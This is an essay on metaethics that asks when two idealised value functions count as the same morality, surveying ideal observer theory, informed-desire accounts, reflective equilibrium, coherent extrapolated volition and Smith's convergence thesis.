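# When two idealised value functions count as the same morality, and when they differ in kind

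## What it means for two moralities to be the same

Moral disagreement is one of the oldest problems in metaethics, the branch of philosophy that asks what moral claims mean and what, if anything, makes them true. People revise their moral opinions when they learn facts, hear arguments or notice that two of their convictions conflict, and several theories identify what is right with the values that would remain at the end of this process. On those theories, it matters a great deal whether two people, or two cultures, would end up with the same morality. To tell whether they would, we need an account of when two moralities are the same, and the word "same" covers several relations that can hold separately.

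### Values before and after reflection

A *value function* is a rule that ranks or scores possible outcomes or acts by how good they are. A person can have one without being able to state it. Someone who would always save a stranger from a fire before saving a painting has a value function that ranks saving the stranger higher, even if she says otherwise.

Most rankings rest on other rankings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) illustrates this by asking why it is good to help people in need. It is good because they get what they need, and that is good, perhaps, because it brings them pleasure. The answers eventually stop at something that "just is" good, which has *intrinsic value* because it is good for its own sake. Things earlier in the chain are good for the sake of something else, and those that are good as a means to it have *instrumental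 value*. Instrumental values depend on facts in a way that intrinsic ones do not. A person who supports the death penalty only because she thinks it deters murder has reason to stop supporting it if she learns that it does not, but her opinion of murder does not change.

*Starting values* are the values a person or group has before any such correction. *Idealisation* is the hypothetical process of adding facts, argument and consistency that turns starting values into idealised ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Morality* compares morality to food. What people actually regard as food is a jumble, since it includes things with no nourishment and leaves out many nourishing things. What they would regard as food if they were rational and fully informed may be more orderly.

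Idealisation would resolve some conflicts but not others. Suppose a mother does not want her son John to play football because players get hurt. If John wants to play only because he believes the game is safe, the injury figures should end the disagreement. In a harder version by the American philosopher Charles Stevenson (1908–1979), quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson*, John agrees with his mother about the dangers and still wants to play. More figures will not help, but another part of idealisation might, since John may never have imagined life with a ruined knee, or may have other aims that an injury would wreck.

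Davis, in *An Alternative to Relativism*, calls a moral disagreement deep if it would survive full information and faultless reasoning on both sides. One of his candidates is whether it is wrong to eat animals that die instantly and without pain. Most real disputes are only partly about facts. In another of Stevenson's examples, a union and a company argue over wages. They disagree about how far the cost of living has risen and what the firm can afford, but they also want different things, so they could agree on every figure and still have an ethical issue to resolve.

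### Three questions in one

Someone who asks whether two people hold "the same morality" may want to know whether their value functions give the same verdicts, whether the two are talking about the same thing when they call an act right, or whether their values are similar enough to count as variants of a single morality.

To tell whether two moralities are the same, we have to compare their verdicts in the same circumstances. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004), a person who judges customs by their consequences approves of polygamy in one society and condemns it in another, but holds the same morality in both cases. Similarly, Barrett (2026) notes in *Morality* that cultures differ over what to wear to a wedding or a funeral, but that one principle, not to be rude, may underlie the different rules. Two value functions are *formally equivalent*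 if they always recommend the same choices when applied to the same options with the same facts.

Two speakers have a *shared subject* when their word "right" is about the same thing, so that one can be mistaken where the other is correct. MacFarlane (2006), in *Relativism and Disagreement*, points out that if "delicious" means "tastes good to me", a man who calls apples delicious and a woman who denies it do not contradict each other, any more than two people do when one says "My name is John" and the other says "My name is not John". Two people can also fail to disagree when one accepts the very statement that the other rejects. If someone asserts at two o'clock that Joe is sitting, and someone else denies it at three, both may be correct. MacFarlane's working test for disagreement, which he admits has flaws, therefore also requires that the acceptance and the rejection cannot both be accurate.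 The definition of a shared subject follows the spirit of that requirement.

Closeness is a looser notion. The philosopher David Wong describes several moralities, each true for the society that lives by it, that share values such as individual rights and social utility but prioritise them differently. Bernard Gert also held that people can rank harms and benefits differently with no unique right answer, yet he was certainly no relativist, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. They agree on much about how values can be ranked, but differ over how many moralities to count. This suggests that closeness depends partly on where we choose to draw a boundary.

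Two people can reach the same moral verdict without talking about the same thing. Suppose the crudest kind of subjectivism is true, so that calling an act wrong only reports one's own disapproval, and Jane and Eric both condemn eating meat. Their verdicts match, but each is describing only their own attitude, so if Eric changed his mind, his new opinion would have no bearing on Jane's claim. People can also reach different verdicts about the same thing, as when one spouse says their wedding anniversary is in June and the other says July. Utilitarians and Kantians at least seem to disagree in this way, since they offer rival accounts of what makes an act right and each side thinks the other is wrong.

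Two value functions that are close may still give different verdicts, and they may not be about the same subject. Two sisters might share all their values except that one gives slightly more weight to family loyalty. They will agree about nearly everything until their brother commits a crime and they have to decide whether to turn him in. And even if two diners' tastes differ only slightly, there is still no question that either of them could be mistaken about.

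There may be a limit to how much two moralities can differ in their verdicts and still be about the same subject. Donald Davidson argued that if a foreign people seemed to hold enough false beliefs about trees, their word probably would not mean "tree", and he thought the same went for values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports one reply, that moral words may behave more like "amusing". People laugh at very different things without anyone suspecting that the word has been mistranslated.

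### What depends on the answer

When two people disagree about the same subject, argument may show which of them is wrong, as well as persuade. In a *mere difference*, the parties want different things and have no common question to disagree about. They can bargain, part or fight. Talking may still change what one of them wants, but it cannot show that the person was mistaken about something they were both trying to get right.

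Stevenson would have objected to the word "mere". He said that when one person wants to dine where there is music and the other wants a quiet restaurant, they disagree in an ordinary sense, which he called disagreement in attitude as opposed to disagreement in belief. He also thought that in such disagreements each side could influence the other to the benefit of both, and that is true of many quarrels. But the contrast still holds, because neither diner can be wrong about anything except how much they will enjoy the evening.

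In *Why I am an Objectivist about Ethics (And Why You Are, Too)*, Enoch argues that moral disagreement feels like a dispute about fact rather than a difference in taste. He asks readers to compare an argument over milk and bitter chocolate with one over whether human activity affects global warming, and then to imagine arguing about abortion. To him the abortion argument feels exactly like the climate one, and he predicts that readers will feel the same. The evidence supports this prediction only in part. In experiments surveyed by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, psychologists and philosophers described a moral disagreement and asked people whether at most one side could be correct. Many said yes, but a significant number did not, and yes was more common when the two sides came from the same culture than when they came from very different ones. Enoch claims only that moral talk aspires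 to objectivity, and he grants that it is a further question whether there are any moral facts for it to be right about.

His second argument, made in *How Objectivity Matters* and a later book, starts from how people ought to behave in a conflict. Manne and Sobel set it out in *Disagreeing about How to Disagree* before attacking it. If two friends want to spend the afternoon together, but one prefers tennis and the other a film, they should take turns or toss a coin. If one of them knows the way to grandmother's house and the other is mistaken, the one who knows may stand her ground. People may often stand their ground in moral conflicts too. He concludes that moral conflicts resemble disputes about facts, and that theories that reduce them to clashing preferences get the ethics of disagreement wrong.

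Manne and Sobel doubt the starting contrast between conflicts of preference and moral disputes. A man who has two watches and wants to keep both does not owe one to a neighbour who wants them. Nor should a lacrosse fan become indifferent between Syracuse and Cornell because someone else supports the other team. They suspect that the pressure to compromise in the tennis case comes from the friends' wish to spend the day together. The same pressure arises in a moral dispute when people need to act together. If two rescuers can save a child only by acting together, but disagree about which method is morally slightly better, they should toss a coin.

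The rescue case is persuasive, and it narrows what depends on having a shared subject. People answering the same question may still have to compromise, and people answering different questions may be entitled to refuse. But the possibility of error does depend on a shared subject. A woman who learns that a wiser stranger's idealised values differ from her own has some reason to wonder whether she has missed something if they are answering the same question, but not if they merely want different things.

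When argument cannot settle a moral conflict, there may be options besides bargaining, separation and force. Wong expects some serious moral conflicts to be permanent, and he argues that any adequate morality will therefore include the value of "accommodation", which means keeping relations peaceful, compromising, and trying to learn from the other side. Bernard Williams pointed to cases in which nothing practical is at stake. Nobody now could take up the outlook of a medieval samurai, and Williams thought it inappropriate to call such an outlook just or unjust. His critics ask why distance should make these judgments inappropriate, and he does not seem to have a good answer.

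### A different morality, or no morality at all

Calling something a different morality implies that it is a morality, and many value functions are not. A rule that ranks outcomes by the number of paperclips in them and a taste for quiet restaurants are both value functions, but neither is a morality.

*The Definition of Morality* distinguishes two uses of the word "morality". In the descriptive use, a morality is a code of conduct that a society or group puts forward, or that an individual accepts for herself, and there are many of them. In the normative use, morality is the code that all rational people would put forward under specified conditions. The phrase "a different morality" makes sense in the descriptive use but is close to a contradiction in the normative use, where a rival code looks more like a mistaken theory of morality.

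Even in the descriptive sense of "morality", some codes of conduct don't count as moralities. Law has written penalties and officials to apply them, religion includes stories about the past as well as guidance, and Hobbes put table manners under "small morals". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds little that all moralities share beyond a concern to limit harm to at least some people, so a code that permits terrible things to be done to outsiders for the sake of the group still qualifies. Wong prefers to define morality by its functions, which are to promote social cooperation, help people order their own motives and reduce harm. Some actual moralities do these jobs badly, though a defender can reply that something can have a function and perform it badly, as a failing heart does. Barrett, writing in 2026, describes the boundary as unresolved. This matters less in extreme cases.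 A value function that gave no weight to harm to anybody and did nothing to help its holders live together would fail both the encyclopedia's test and Wong's, and it would be misleading to list it as one more morality alongside Wong's.

### How the main positions see the question

*Realists* hold that there are moral truths independent of what people think or practise, so two conflicting value functions, however idealised, are rival answers to the same question and cannot both be right. *Relativists* hold that a moral judgment is true only relative to the standards of some person or group, so each function may be right for its own holders. *Expressivists* hold that a moral judgment expresses an attitude such as approval or disapproval. On their view, the parties disagree because no course of action could satisfy both attitudes, whether or not any fact would settle the matter.

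Davis argues that a realist can expect lasting divergence in people's values without being a relativist. He defends what he calls divergentism, the view that moral claims are true or false, that their truth is not relative to anyone's standards, and that two people who have all the relevant information and reason without error might still disagree for ever. At least one of them would be wrong, in a special sense that involves neither ignorance nor a mistake in reasoning. This is a strange position, and Crispin Wright, who once argued for it at length, gave it up in response to an objection. But if the position is even coherent, a difference between two idealised value functions would not by itself show that their holders had been talking about different things, or that each was right by their own standards.

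## How idealised values are defined

Davis's two disputants have all the relevant information and reason without error, but this is only one way to define idealisation. Other philosophers add impartiality, a vivid imagination or the company of other people, and some start from a whole society's values instead of one person's. These procedures can give different results for the same person, so we need to know how each one works before asking whether two people's idealised values match.

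### Firth's ideal observer

In 1952 the philosopher Roderick Firth proposed that when we call an act right, we mean that any ideal observer would react to it in a particular way under particular conditions. An ideal observer is an imaginary judge with a set of traits that Firth listed. It knows every non-ethical fact; Firth left out ethical facts because including them would make the definition circular. It is "omnipercipient", meaning it can picture all those facts, including what each possible act would do to everybody, as vividly as if it were seeing them. It is disinterested, so it does not favour its own child or country, and dispassionate, so it feels no jealousy or love towards particular people. It is consistent, so it always reacts to the same act in the same way. Otherwise it is a normal human being. Ben-Moshe's *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory* quotes Firth's admission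 that any plausible description of such an observer "will be a partial description of God".

This procedure uses no one's starting values, except any that are part of normal human nature. The resulting reactions are not any particular person's, and they determine what is right for everyone. Kawall (2006), in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories*, stresses that acts are right because the observer would approve of them, rather than the observer detecting a rightness they already have.

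Kawall argues that we don't need omniscience to know that an ideal observer would react badly to torture, just as we don't need sonar to predict what a bat will do. That argument works for torture, but the cases that matter most when we compare moralities are those in which decent, well-informed people already disagree. In those cases, each side can believe that the observer would agree with them.

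Ben-Moshe thinks Firth made the observer so remote from human feeling that it is unclear why its verdicts should bind or move us. He instead builds his observer from ordinary experience, following Adam Smith. On this account, we judge our neighbours and they judge us, and we notice that some of them are misinformed or have a personal stake. Because we want to deserve praise as well as receive it, we imagine a bystander who knows the facts and has no stake.

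A bystander of this kind may do no more than apply one society's standards fairly. In a slaveholding society, he might be impartial among the people he counts but leave out slaves. Ben-Moshe therefore adds a universal spectator, who considers everyone an act affects and can judge the society's standards themselves. This spectator would reject slavery but still accept some local differences. Smith observed that a degree of politeness admired in Russia would pass for barbarism at the French court, and he thought each nation's manners generally suited its situation. So a society's idealised values depend on whether we use its own spectator or the universal one.

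### Brandt and Railton on the informed self

Another family of theories starts with a particular person and lets her keep her attachments. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, traces it to John Stuart Mill, who held that if someone fully acquainted with two options prefers one for its own sake, and not on moral grounds, that option is better for her. On a *full information account*, a person's good is determined by all or some of the preferences she would have if she knew all about the world and about what each life open to her would be like. Counting only some of these preferences leaves room for self-sacrifice, since a well-informed woman may prefer that her brother get a kidney even if that is worse for her.

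In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt asked what would happen to a person's desires if she repeatedly brought the relevant facts to mind, vividly and at the right moments. He called this exercise cognitive psychotherapy, and called a desire rational if it would survive the exercise or arise from it. She need not be omniscient, because the facts are limited to those available from the science of her day and public evidence. Brandt excluded persuasion by prestige, reward, punishment or loaded language because he wanted only the facts to change her desires.

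Suppose a man hoards food because he went hungry as a child. Brandt would call the urge irrational if it would fade once the man had thought often enough about his full larder and the shop on the corner. If it would persist, it is rational, even if it seems odd to others. The man's idealised values are his own desires, without those that thinking about the facts would extinguish and with any that it would create. To get from these values to morality, Brandt asked which moral code fully rational people would support for a society in which they expected to spend their lives.

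Peter Railton, in articles published in 1986, separated the person who has the information from the person who needs the advice. We imagine someone who knows herself and her circumstances fully and vivid­ly and makes no mistakes in reasoning, and ask what she would want her actual, ignorant self to want. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk, without realising that he is dehydrated and that milk is hard to digest. A fully informed Lonnie would want him to want clear fluids. The informed self gives advice rather than an example to copy, because her needs are different. She has no use for a map or a second medical opinion, but she may well want her actual self to get both. Railton's account of what is right, as opposed to what is good for one person, assumes the same full information and counts the interests of everyone affected equally.

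### Rawls's reflective equilibrium

John Rawls, the American political philosopher, started from moral convictions instead of desires. Kauppinen and Hirvelä (2022), in *Reflective Equilibrium*, describe the procedure he set out in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). We begin with our "considered judgments", which are what remains after we set aside opinions that we hold without confidence, or that we formed in ignorance, in the heat of emotion or with our own interests at stake. We then look for principles that match them. Where a principle and a judgment conflict we revise one or the other, and we go back and forth until everything fits. Even a conviction as firm as the injustice of racial discrimination is only provisionally fixed. (Rawls did not test principles directly. He adjusted his description of an imaginary agreement, made by people who do not know their own talents or social position,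 until the principles they would choose matched our judgments.)

Reflective equilibrium is *narrow* if only judgments and principles go into it. It is *wide* if we also consider rival conceptions and the arguments for them, which can draw on psychology, economics or metaphysics.

Kauppinen and Hirvelä give the example of Oona, who wants to know what makes a distribution of wealth just. She believes that hard work deserves a reward, that we should leave people's economic choices alone unless they harm others, and that taxes should provide a good life for everyone. She also believes that the American economic system is unjust, but she sets that belief aside because she suspects she may only envy the very rich. She holds, as a background belief, that determinism is true and that nobody is therefore morally responsible for anything. She compares a roughly utilitarian principle, which divides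 resources to maximise total well-being, with a Rawlsian one, which guarantees fair access to social advantage and lets people keep what they deserve under rules that do most for the worst off.

Neither principle fits everything she believes. She trusts her moral convictions more than her opinions about free will, and she settles on the Rawlsian principle after some repairs. She now says that hard workers are entitled to their rewards, not that they deserve them, and that taxes should pay for education and healthcare instead of a good life for all. This process started with her convictions and some arguments, and it produced a coherent set of principles and judgments that are still her own.

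Most philosophers now treat this as a method for justifying moral beliefs, and a realist can use it that way. Rawls also suggested setting moral truth aside and studying the moral conceptions that people hold or would hold under suitable conditions. Used like this, the method is an idealisation in the sense meant in this report. A few philosophers go further and say that coherence makes moral beliefs true. That view has never been popular, because it implies that torture might be wrong for one person and not for another.

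### Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) asked what people should build a superintelligent machine to do, without letting its programmers impose their own moral opinions on everyone else. He answered that it should act on the extrapolated volition of humankind, where individual volitions cohere.

The simplest extrapolation gives a person a fact they lack. Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, so in one sense Fred wants box B. Yudkowsky also allows for people thinking faster and better, and for their wishes about what sort of people to be. Suppose Fred has decided to murder Steve and says his reason is that Steve hurts others. In fact Fred hates Steve, but he also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow his hatred. If a less hateful Fred would be horrified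 by the plan, his extrapolated volition does not include the murder. The extrapolation also has to model people growing up further together, because nobody forms their values alone.

Yudkowsky uses three quantities, which he admits are ad hoc, to describe how the extrapolation went. *Spread* is how unpredictable the result is, as when someone has a 30 per cent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when he would not want the banana if he got it but would complain if he didn't get it. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as he is now. He would readily agree with a short-distance result once he heard the explanation, would need long education and argument before a medium-distance result seemed obvious in retrospect, and would find a long-distance result incomprehensible. Distance is between a person and his own idealised self,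 so it does not measure how far apart two people are.

The procedure then has to produce a single output from billions of people. Coherence rises as more people agree, as they care more strongly and as their views are more settled, and it falls with opposition. A strong, clear preference of 10 per cent of humanity might therefore outweigh a weak, muddled preference of 60 per cent. Yudkowsky also proposed that the machine should need more agreement to steer humanity towards a specific future than to keep it away from one. For example, an 80 per cent chance that our distant future selves would attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons we cannot understand, would not justify filling people's lives with cheesecake, but it would probably justify stopping anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have.

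Before he finished the paper, he moved this rule to a list of auxiliary features that a good future might have. He had come to see extrapolated volition mainly as a way to ask humanity what procedure it would want, and he worried that a built-in requirement for broad agreement would make the programmers' first attempt too hard to replace.

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a reference-site entry presenting Yudkowsky's later version, also covers what to do when people's volitions do not cohere. If nearly everyone would want to avoid being turned into paperclips but would disagree about pizza toppings, the machine should prevent the paperclips and leave the pizza alone. If the volitions cohered nowhere, the entry advises suspecting that somebody had defined extrapolation badly. This advice may be sensible engineering, but it makes the procedure a poor test of whether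 humanity shares any values, because those who run it would treat a finding of no shared values as a fault in the procedure.

### One person, several results

It may be impossible to construct the fully informed self. Between 1988 and 1995 David Velleman, Connie Rosati, Don Loeb and Sobel all doubted that anyone could have an accurate impression of every life open to her. In Sobel's example, a woman who wants to compare all her possible first kisses has to know what each is like, but after one she can no longer experience another as someone who has never been kissed. If she forgot each kiss before the next and recovered all the memories at the end, she would have to weigh a thousand first kisses at once, and it is hard to believe that this would leave her tastes unchanged. Rosati argued that what a life is like depends partly on who is living it, so a person who could appreciate both a hermit's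 life and a politician's from the inside might no longer have much in common with the one she is supposed to advise.

Even if we could solve that problem, the order in which a person meets the facts and arguments could still affect her final view. A man might read a vet's memoir about slaughterhouses and then a philosopher's defence of eating meat, and find the defence glib. If he had read the defence first, he might have found the memoir sentimental. He has read both in either case, so requiring full information does not determine which outcome counts as his idealised view.

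Kauppinen and Hirvelä accept that where people end up in reflective equilibrium depends on the choices they make along the way, and that on many versions of the method two people could start from the same place and reach different equilibria. For example, if Oona had trusted determinism more, she could have dropped her beliefs about reward and economic freedom and accepted the utilitarian principle, and the result would have been just as coherent. The method does not determine which she should have given up. The method also has many variants. Kauppinen and Hirvelä list eight points at which a user has to choose between two options, such as whether the subject is an individual or a group, which gives 2⁸ = 256 variants.

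It is also unclear which changes to someone's values count as improvements. A blow to the head, a war, a drug or a friendship can all alter them, and we would like to count some of these influences as insight and exclude others as damage. In arithmetic we can reject a teacher whose pupils get wrong answers, but if idealised values are what make moral answers right, we have no independent answers to check an influence against. Suppose ten years in a monastery would teach a stockbroker to despise money without giving him any false beliefs. He now regards such a change as indoctrination, but afterwards he would be glad of it and consider it insight.

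We might exclude influences that would have worked whatever their message, because a sufficiently charismatic abbot could have talked the stockbroker into anything. But most people would have loved a different family if they had grown up in one, and few of us want idealisation to remove that love. The test also fails to exclude some harmful influences, since an idea might influence people through its content and still ruin them.

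Somebody therefore has to choose the procedure, and it is hard to say on what basis. The non-moral facts do not determine how much weight Oona should give to a simple theory over a firm conviction. We could use her present views about how to reflect, but she may be torn about those too, and we would be treating them as infallible when they are as likely to be mistaken as her other beliefs. We could ask which procedure she would choose if idealised, but to answer that we must already know how to idealise her. Requiring the idealised person to endorse the process that produced her does not help much, because a successful brainwashing would pass that test. Ben-Moshe discusses a version of this problem as the need for a further standard by which to judge our standards. He hopes we can construct the right standpoint from the ways in which people already correct one another, but we would still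 have to decide which of those ways to trust.

Yudkowsky wanted volitions "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated", but he recognised that a procedure that revises itself still needs a starting definition. He conceded that different reasonable starting definitions might lead to different endpoints, each best by its own criterion. He accepted this "as long as we end up in a Nice Place to Live". That standard is less useful for judging whether two endpoints are the same morality than for designing a machine.

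The rule for combining people's values can matter as much as the values themselves. Under one proposed rule, people bargain, and if they fail to agree, a randomly chosen person becomes dictator. Thomas Cederborg objected to this rule, and Yudkowsky accepted the objection in a note he added to the Arbital entry in 2023. Suppose 1 per cent of people want to create a hell for everyone else, hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good, and any other dictator would provide heaven. For the other 99 per cent, failing to agree then has an expected value of 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, which is worse than getting nothing. They would do better to give the 1 per cent all the resources in return for a promise not to create hell. A different fallback would give the 1 per cent far less power without changing what anybody wants.

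The possible outcomes are still limited. The stockbroker might become a monk or a philanthropist, but hardly any sequence of books, friends and arguments would leave him devoted to counting blades of grass. If all the plausible versions of him would reject some course of action, he has a good reason to avoid it, even though they disagree about much else.

### Why idealise at all?

In *Why Idealize?* (2005), Enoch asked what reason anyone could have to prefer idealised responses to actual ones. Sobel illustrates the challenge with a watch before replying to it. Someone who wants to know the time has good reason to check her watch's battery, because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be correct and a new battery would be pointless. Similarly, people who think that our desires make things valuable seem to have no reason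 to correct those desires.

Defenders of idealised desires might say that their theories give more plausible results, since they do not imply that a man who mistakes petrol for gin should drink it. Enoch thought this was not enough, because we could devise many theories that fit our intuitions, and it is ad hoc to start from actual desires and then adjust the theory to avoid the embarrassing cases. Another defence is that people do try to imagine their options more fully before they decide what is good for them. In Enoch's view, they do this because they believe, perhaps falsely, that there is an independent truth about value to discover. He conceded that his objection does not apply to a philosopher who regards ordinary thinking about value as confused and offers a replacement for it. As Sobel notes, this exempts many of Enoch's targets, because Brandt, Railton and others offered their theories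 in roughly that spirit.

Sobel agrees that the idealisation has to track something, but he thinks it tracks what the options are like. To test carefully which ice cream someone likes best, we would have her rinse her mouth between flavours and come equally hungry to each, and we would vary the order in case her toothpaste spoiled the first taste. These steps help her find out what each flavour is like, and we can take them without any opinion about which one she ought to prefer. Similarly, a woman who is desperate to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible, wants the marriage she falsely imagines, which she could not have with him.

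Sobel also denies that subjectivists should favour actual desires by default. Enoch had argued that they should, because the appeal of their view lies in tying a person's good to what actually moves her. Sobel replies that if someone has never tasted butter pecan and would love it, the pleasure she gets when she finally tries some is not alien to her. He responds to the suspicion that theorists choose an idealisation to get the answers they already want by saying that nobody with that aim would pick one whose results are so hard to predict.

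Enoch rejected Sobel's reply in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. The reply seems right about information, which is most of what Brandt and Railton ask for. But Sobel offers it only for theories of a person's well-being, and it is hard to extend to the rest of what idealisers want. A mother may know exactly what it would be like to save her own child instead of two strangers, so the need for accurate information gives us no reason to follow Firth in removing her partiality. It also gives us no reason to reduce Fred's hatred, and it doesn't settle how Oona should balance her principles against her convictions.

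In *Fittingness and Idealization*, Kauppinen suggests a rationale for idealising that could cover impartiality. Drawing on David Hume and Adam Smith, he argues that acting on immediate feelings creates practical problems, which people solve by discounting their reactions in some circumstances and trusting them in others. Different problems call for different corrections. For example, an ideal fashion critic may admire a pop star for her brilliant dress sense, while an impartial spectator who knows that she treats her assistants badly may not admire her. This rationale answers Enoch without assuming any independent truth about value. But it also makes the correct idealisation depend on the problems people need to solve, so two societies with different problems might have good reason to idealise differently.

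### Comparing two people's idealised values

Whether two people's idealised values differ therefore depends on the idealisation procedure. On Firth's account, the starting values of a Spartan and a Quaker make no difference, because the ideal observer is not an improved version of either person. If all ideal observers would react alike, the two get the same verdicts. On Brandt's account, the Spartan keeps whatever love of battle would survive repeated and vivid attention to the facts about wounds. With coherent extrapolated volition, both contribute to one result for all humanity, so the result does not show how far apart their values are.

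Let *P*(*a*) be the set of value functions that a procedure *P* could produce from person *a*'s starting values. If *P*(*a*) and *P*(*b*) have no members in common, *a* and *b* will end up with different values however the procedure unfolds. If both sets contain only the same single value function, they will agree. If the sets are larger, the two people can end up with different values by luck, even when the sets are identical. Suppose Oona has a twin with exactly the same convictions, who hears the arguments about free will in a different order and becomes a utilitarian. It would be odd to conclude that the twins had different moralities all along. Before we infer anything about two people from a difference in their results, we have to check that neither could have reached the other's result by a different route.

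People may also disagree about which procedure to use. Scholars who care about consistency might choose reflective equilibrium, while members of a strict religious order might trust prayer and obedience, and think that hearing every rival doctrine corrupts the mind. If we use reflective equilibrium for both groups, some of the order's values may disappear before we compare them. If each group uses its own procedure, some of the difference we find may come from the procedures.

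## How far starting values decide where reflection ends

Even if two people follow the same procedure and make no mistakes, their starting values may decide where they end up. A toy model illustrates how much this depends on the way reflection moves values. In the model, each person has a single value weight between 0 and 1, where 0 means ignoring strangers and 1 means caring about a stranger as much as about one's own child. In each round of reflection, a person takes in some facts and arguments, and her weight moves.

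Suppose each round of reflection halves a person's distance from a common point, say 0.6. Someone who starts at 0.2 moves to 0.4, then 0.5, then 0.55, while someone who starts at 0.9 moves to 0.75, then 0.675. After *n* rounds the gap between them is 0.7/2ⁿ, which is about 0.02 after five rounds. Their starting values affect only how long they take to agree.

Suppose instead that weights below 0.5 drift to 0 and weights above 0.5 drift to 1. Two people who start at 0.49 and 0.51 then end at opposite extremes. If each round squares the odds, *w*/(1 − *w*), they reach about 0.01 and 0.99 after seven rounds. Someone who starts at 0.2 ends at 0, as does the person who started at 0.49. So how much two people agree today may not show whether they are heading for the same morality.

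Luck may matter too, as it did for Oona and her twin. If each round of reflection adds a random nudge to people's values and nothing pulls them back, two people who start with identical values will drift apart. On an unbounded scale, the typical gap between them after 100 rounds is about 14 nudges. If each round also moves each person halfway to a common point, the typical gap never exceeds about 1.6 nudges. Arguments about convergence are largely about whether such a pull exists and whom it affects.

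### Could ideal observers disagree?

Firth's theory still seems to face the problem, even though it ignores everyone's starting values. Apart from the traits he lists, his ideal observer is a normal human being, and normal human beings differ. Suppose a dying woman asks whether her son is safe, and a nurse who knows that he died that morning says yes. Two observers could both have every trait on Firth's list, yet one disapproves of the lie because she cares more about honesty, and the other approves.

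On Firth's account, an act is right or wrong only if every ideal observer would react to it in the same way. If they would disagree about the nurse's lie, it is neither, and her colleagues who later argue that it was right or wrong are all mistaken. Brandt listed among the theory's merits, in a passage Kawall quotes, that it makes moral opinions correct or incorrect. It would still do so if the observers often disagreed, but very few moral opinions would be correct.

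Brandt and, later, Thomas Carson thought ideal observers could disagree, and Carson concluded that ideal observer theory should become relativist. Charles Taliaferro defended Firth's single standard against Carson. A defender can say that any remaining differences between the observers must come from bias or a failure of imagination, which Firth's list of an ideal observer's traits already rules out. That is plausible if one observer is merely squeamish, but less so if they weigh honesty and kindness differently.

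Relativising the theory weakens its account of moral disagreement. *Absolutist-Dispositional Meta-Ethics and Genuine Moral Disagreement* (2022) argues that Firth can explain real moral disagreement partly because his theory is absolute. If an act is right *for* a person when observers with her outlook would approve, the nurse's colleagues no longer contradict each other.

We could also add traits until the observers agree. Campbell (2018), for example, requires the spectator to be benevolent, which would exclude an observer who enjoyed the deathbed scene. But both observers in the example may already be benevolent, and if we kept adding traits until every observer approved of the lie, we would be choosing the judges for their verdict. Carson later proposed that if a suitable God exists, God's preferences settle what is right, and that we need ideal observers only otherwise. With a single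 judge there would be no disagreement, but we would still want to know why that judge's preferences settle what is right.

### Smith's claim that rational agents would converge

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), the philosopher Michael Smith described a fully rational agent as someone who has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones, and deliberates well. She imagines her options properly, isn't depressed or apathetic, and has desires that form a coherent whole. This description doesn't specify what she desires, but Smith claimed that rationality would lead all such agents to the same desires. If it would not, he argued, nobody has a normative reason (a consideration that justifies an action) to do anything.

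Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, rejects Smith's case for both claims, but first asks what counts as having the same desires. Perhaps all rational agents want a good life, though they certainly don't all want to hear *Exile on Main Street* played very loud. If Smith could describe people's desires more vaguely whenever they seemed to differ, he would always find convergence, but it would not amount to moral agreement.

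Smith also compares desires from each agent's own point of view. If two diners, Ann and Beth, both want Ann to have the bigger slice of cake, they want the same outcome, but their desires differ in Smith's sense because only Ann wants the cake for herself. If each wants the bigger slice for herself, their desires match, and they will fight over it. A world of egoists who cared only about their own pleasure would therefore count as convergence. Howard (2024), in *Convergence and the agent's point of view*, examines a related tension between Smith's claim that ideal desires are the same for everyone and his acceptance of special reasons such as a parent's. Two mothers who would each save her own child first rank the outcomes differently, yet it is natural to say they share a morality.

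Tastes are a more obvious obstacle, since no amount of information will make everyone prefer chocolate to vanilla. Smith replied that a person's tastes are part of her circumstances. A beer drinker can agree that he would have a reason to go to a good wine bar if he preferred wine. Sobel thinks this reply may succeed for preferences that we are willing to treat as tastes. But he quotes the philosopher Allan Gibbard, who dislikes spinach but would happily eat it if he came to like it. Gibbard also wants not to be cruel, even if he comes to want to be, and he calls this second kind of preference an ideal.

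For Smith to be right, rational agents would have to agree about which preferences are tastes and share all their ideals, including personal ideals that have little to do with morality. For example, some people want to dress fashionably even in a future in which they no longer care about clothes. Becoming fully rational would have to lead everyone to adopt this ideal or lead those who have it to drop it, and it is hard to think of a fact or argument that would do either.

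Smith's claim that reasons depend on convergence is even less plausible. It implies that if rational agents failed to converge, nobody would have a reason to avoid pain. Smith worried that desires a person happens to have are too arbitrary to justify anything. Sobel answers that his liking for chocolate is arbitrary in this way but still gives him a reason to choose chocolate.

Smith also argued from history that moral debate has tended to produce agreement, even in disputes that once looked hopeless, so we could have some confidence that full rationality would settle the rest. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* explains that realists committed to convergence need something like this, because they have to say that reasonable people could in principle settle most moral disputes by argument. (Davis's divergentist would not accept that commitment.) Sobel objects that much past agreement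 came from religious authority, factual error, force or guile, or from debate among people who already shared an upbringing and a moral vocabulary. Smith needs cases in which facts and logic led people from radically different cultures to agree.

### Can rationality exclude Caligula?

Gibbard also imagined an ideally coherent Caligula who wants to make other people suffer. We can suppose he has none of the false beliefs and conflicting aims that the historical emperor presumably had. Telling him how much torture hurts will not change his mind, because the pain is why he likes it, and imagining the pain more vividly will only increase his enjoyment. He can admit that a second Caligula would have just as much reason to torture him, and still do everything he can to prevent it, without being inconsistent.

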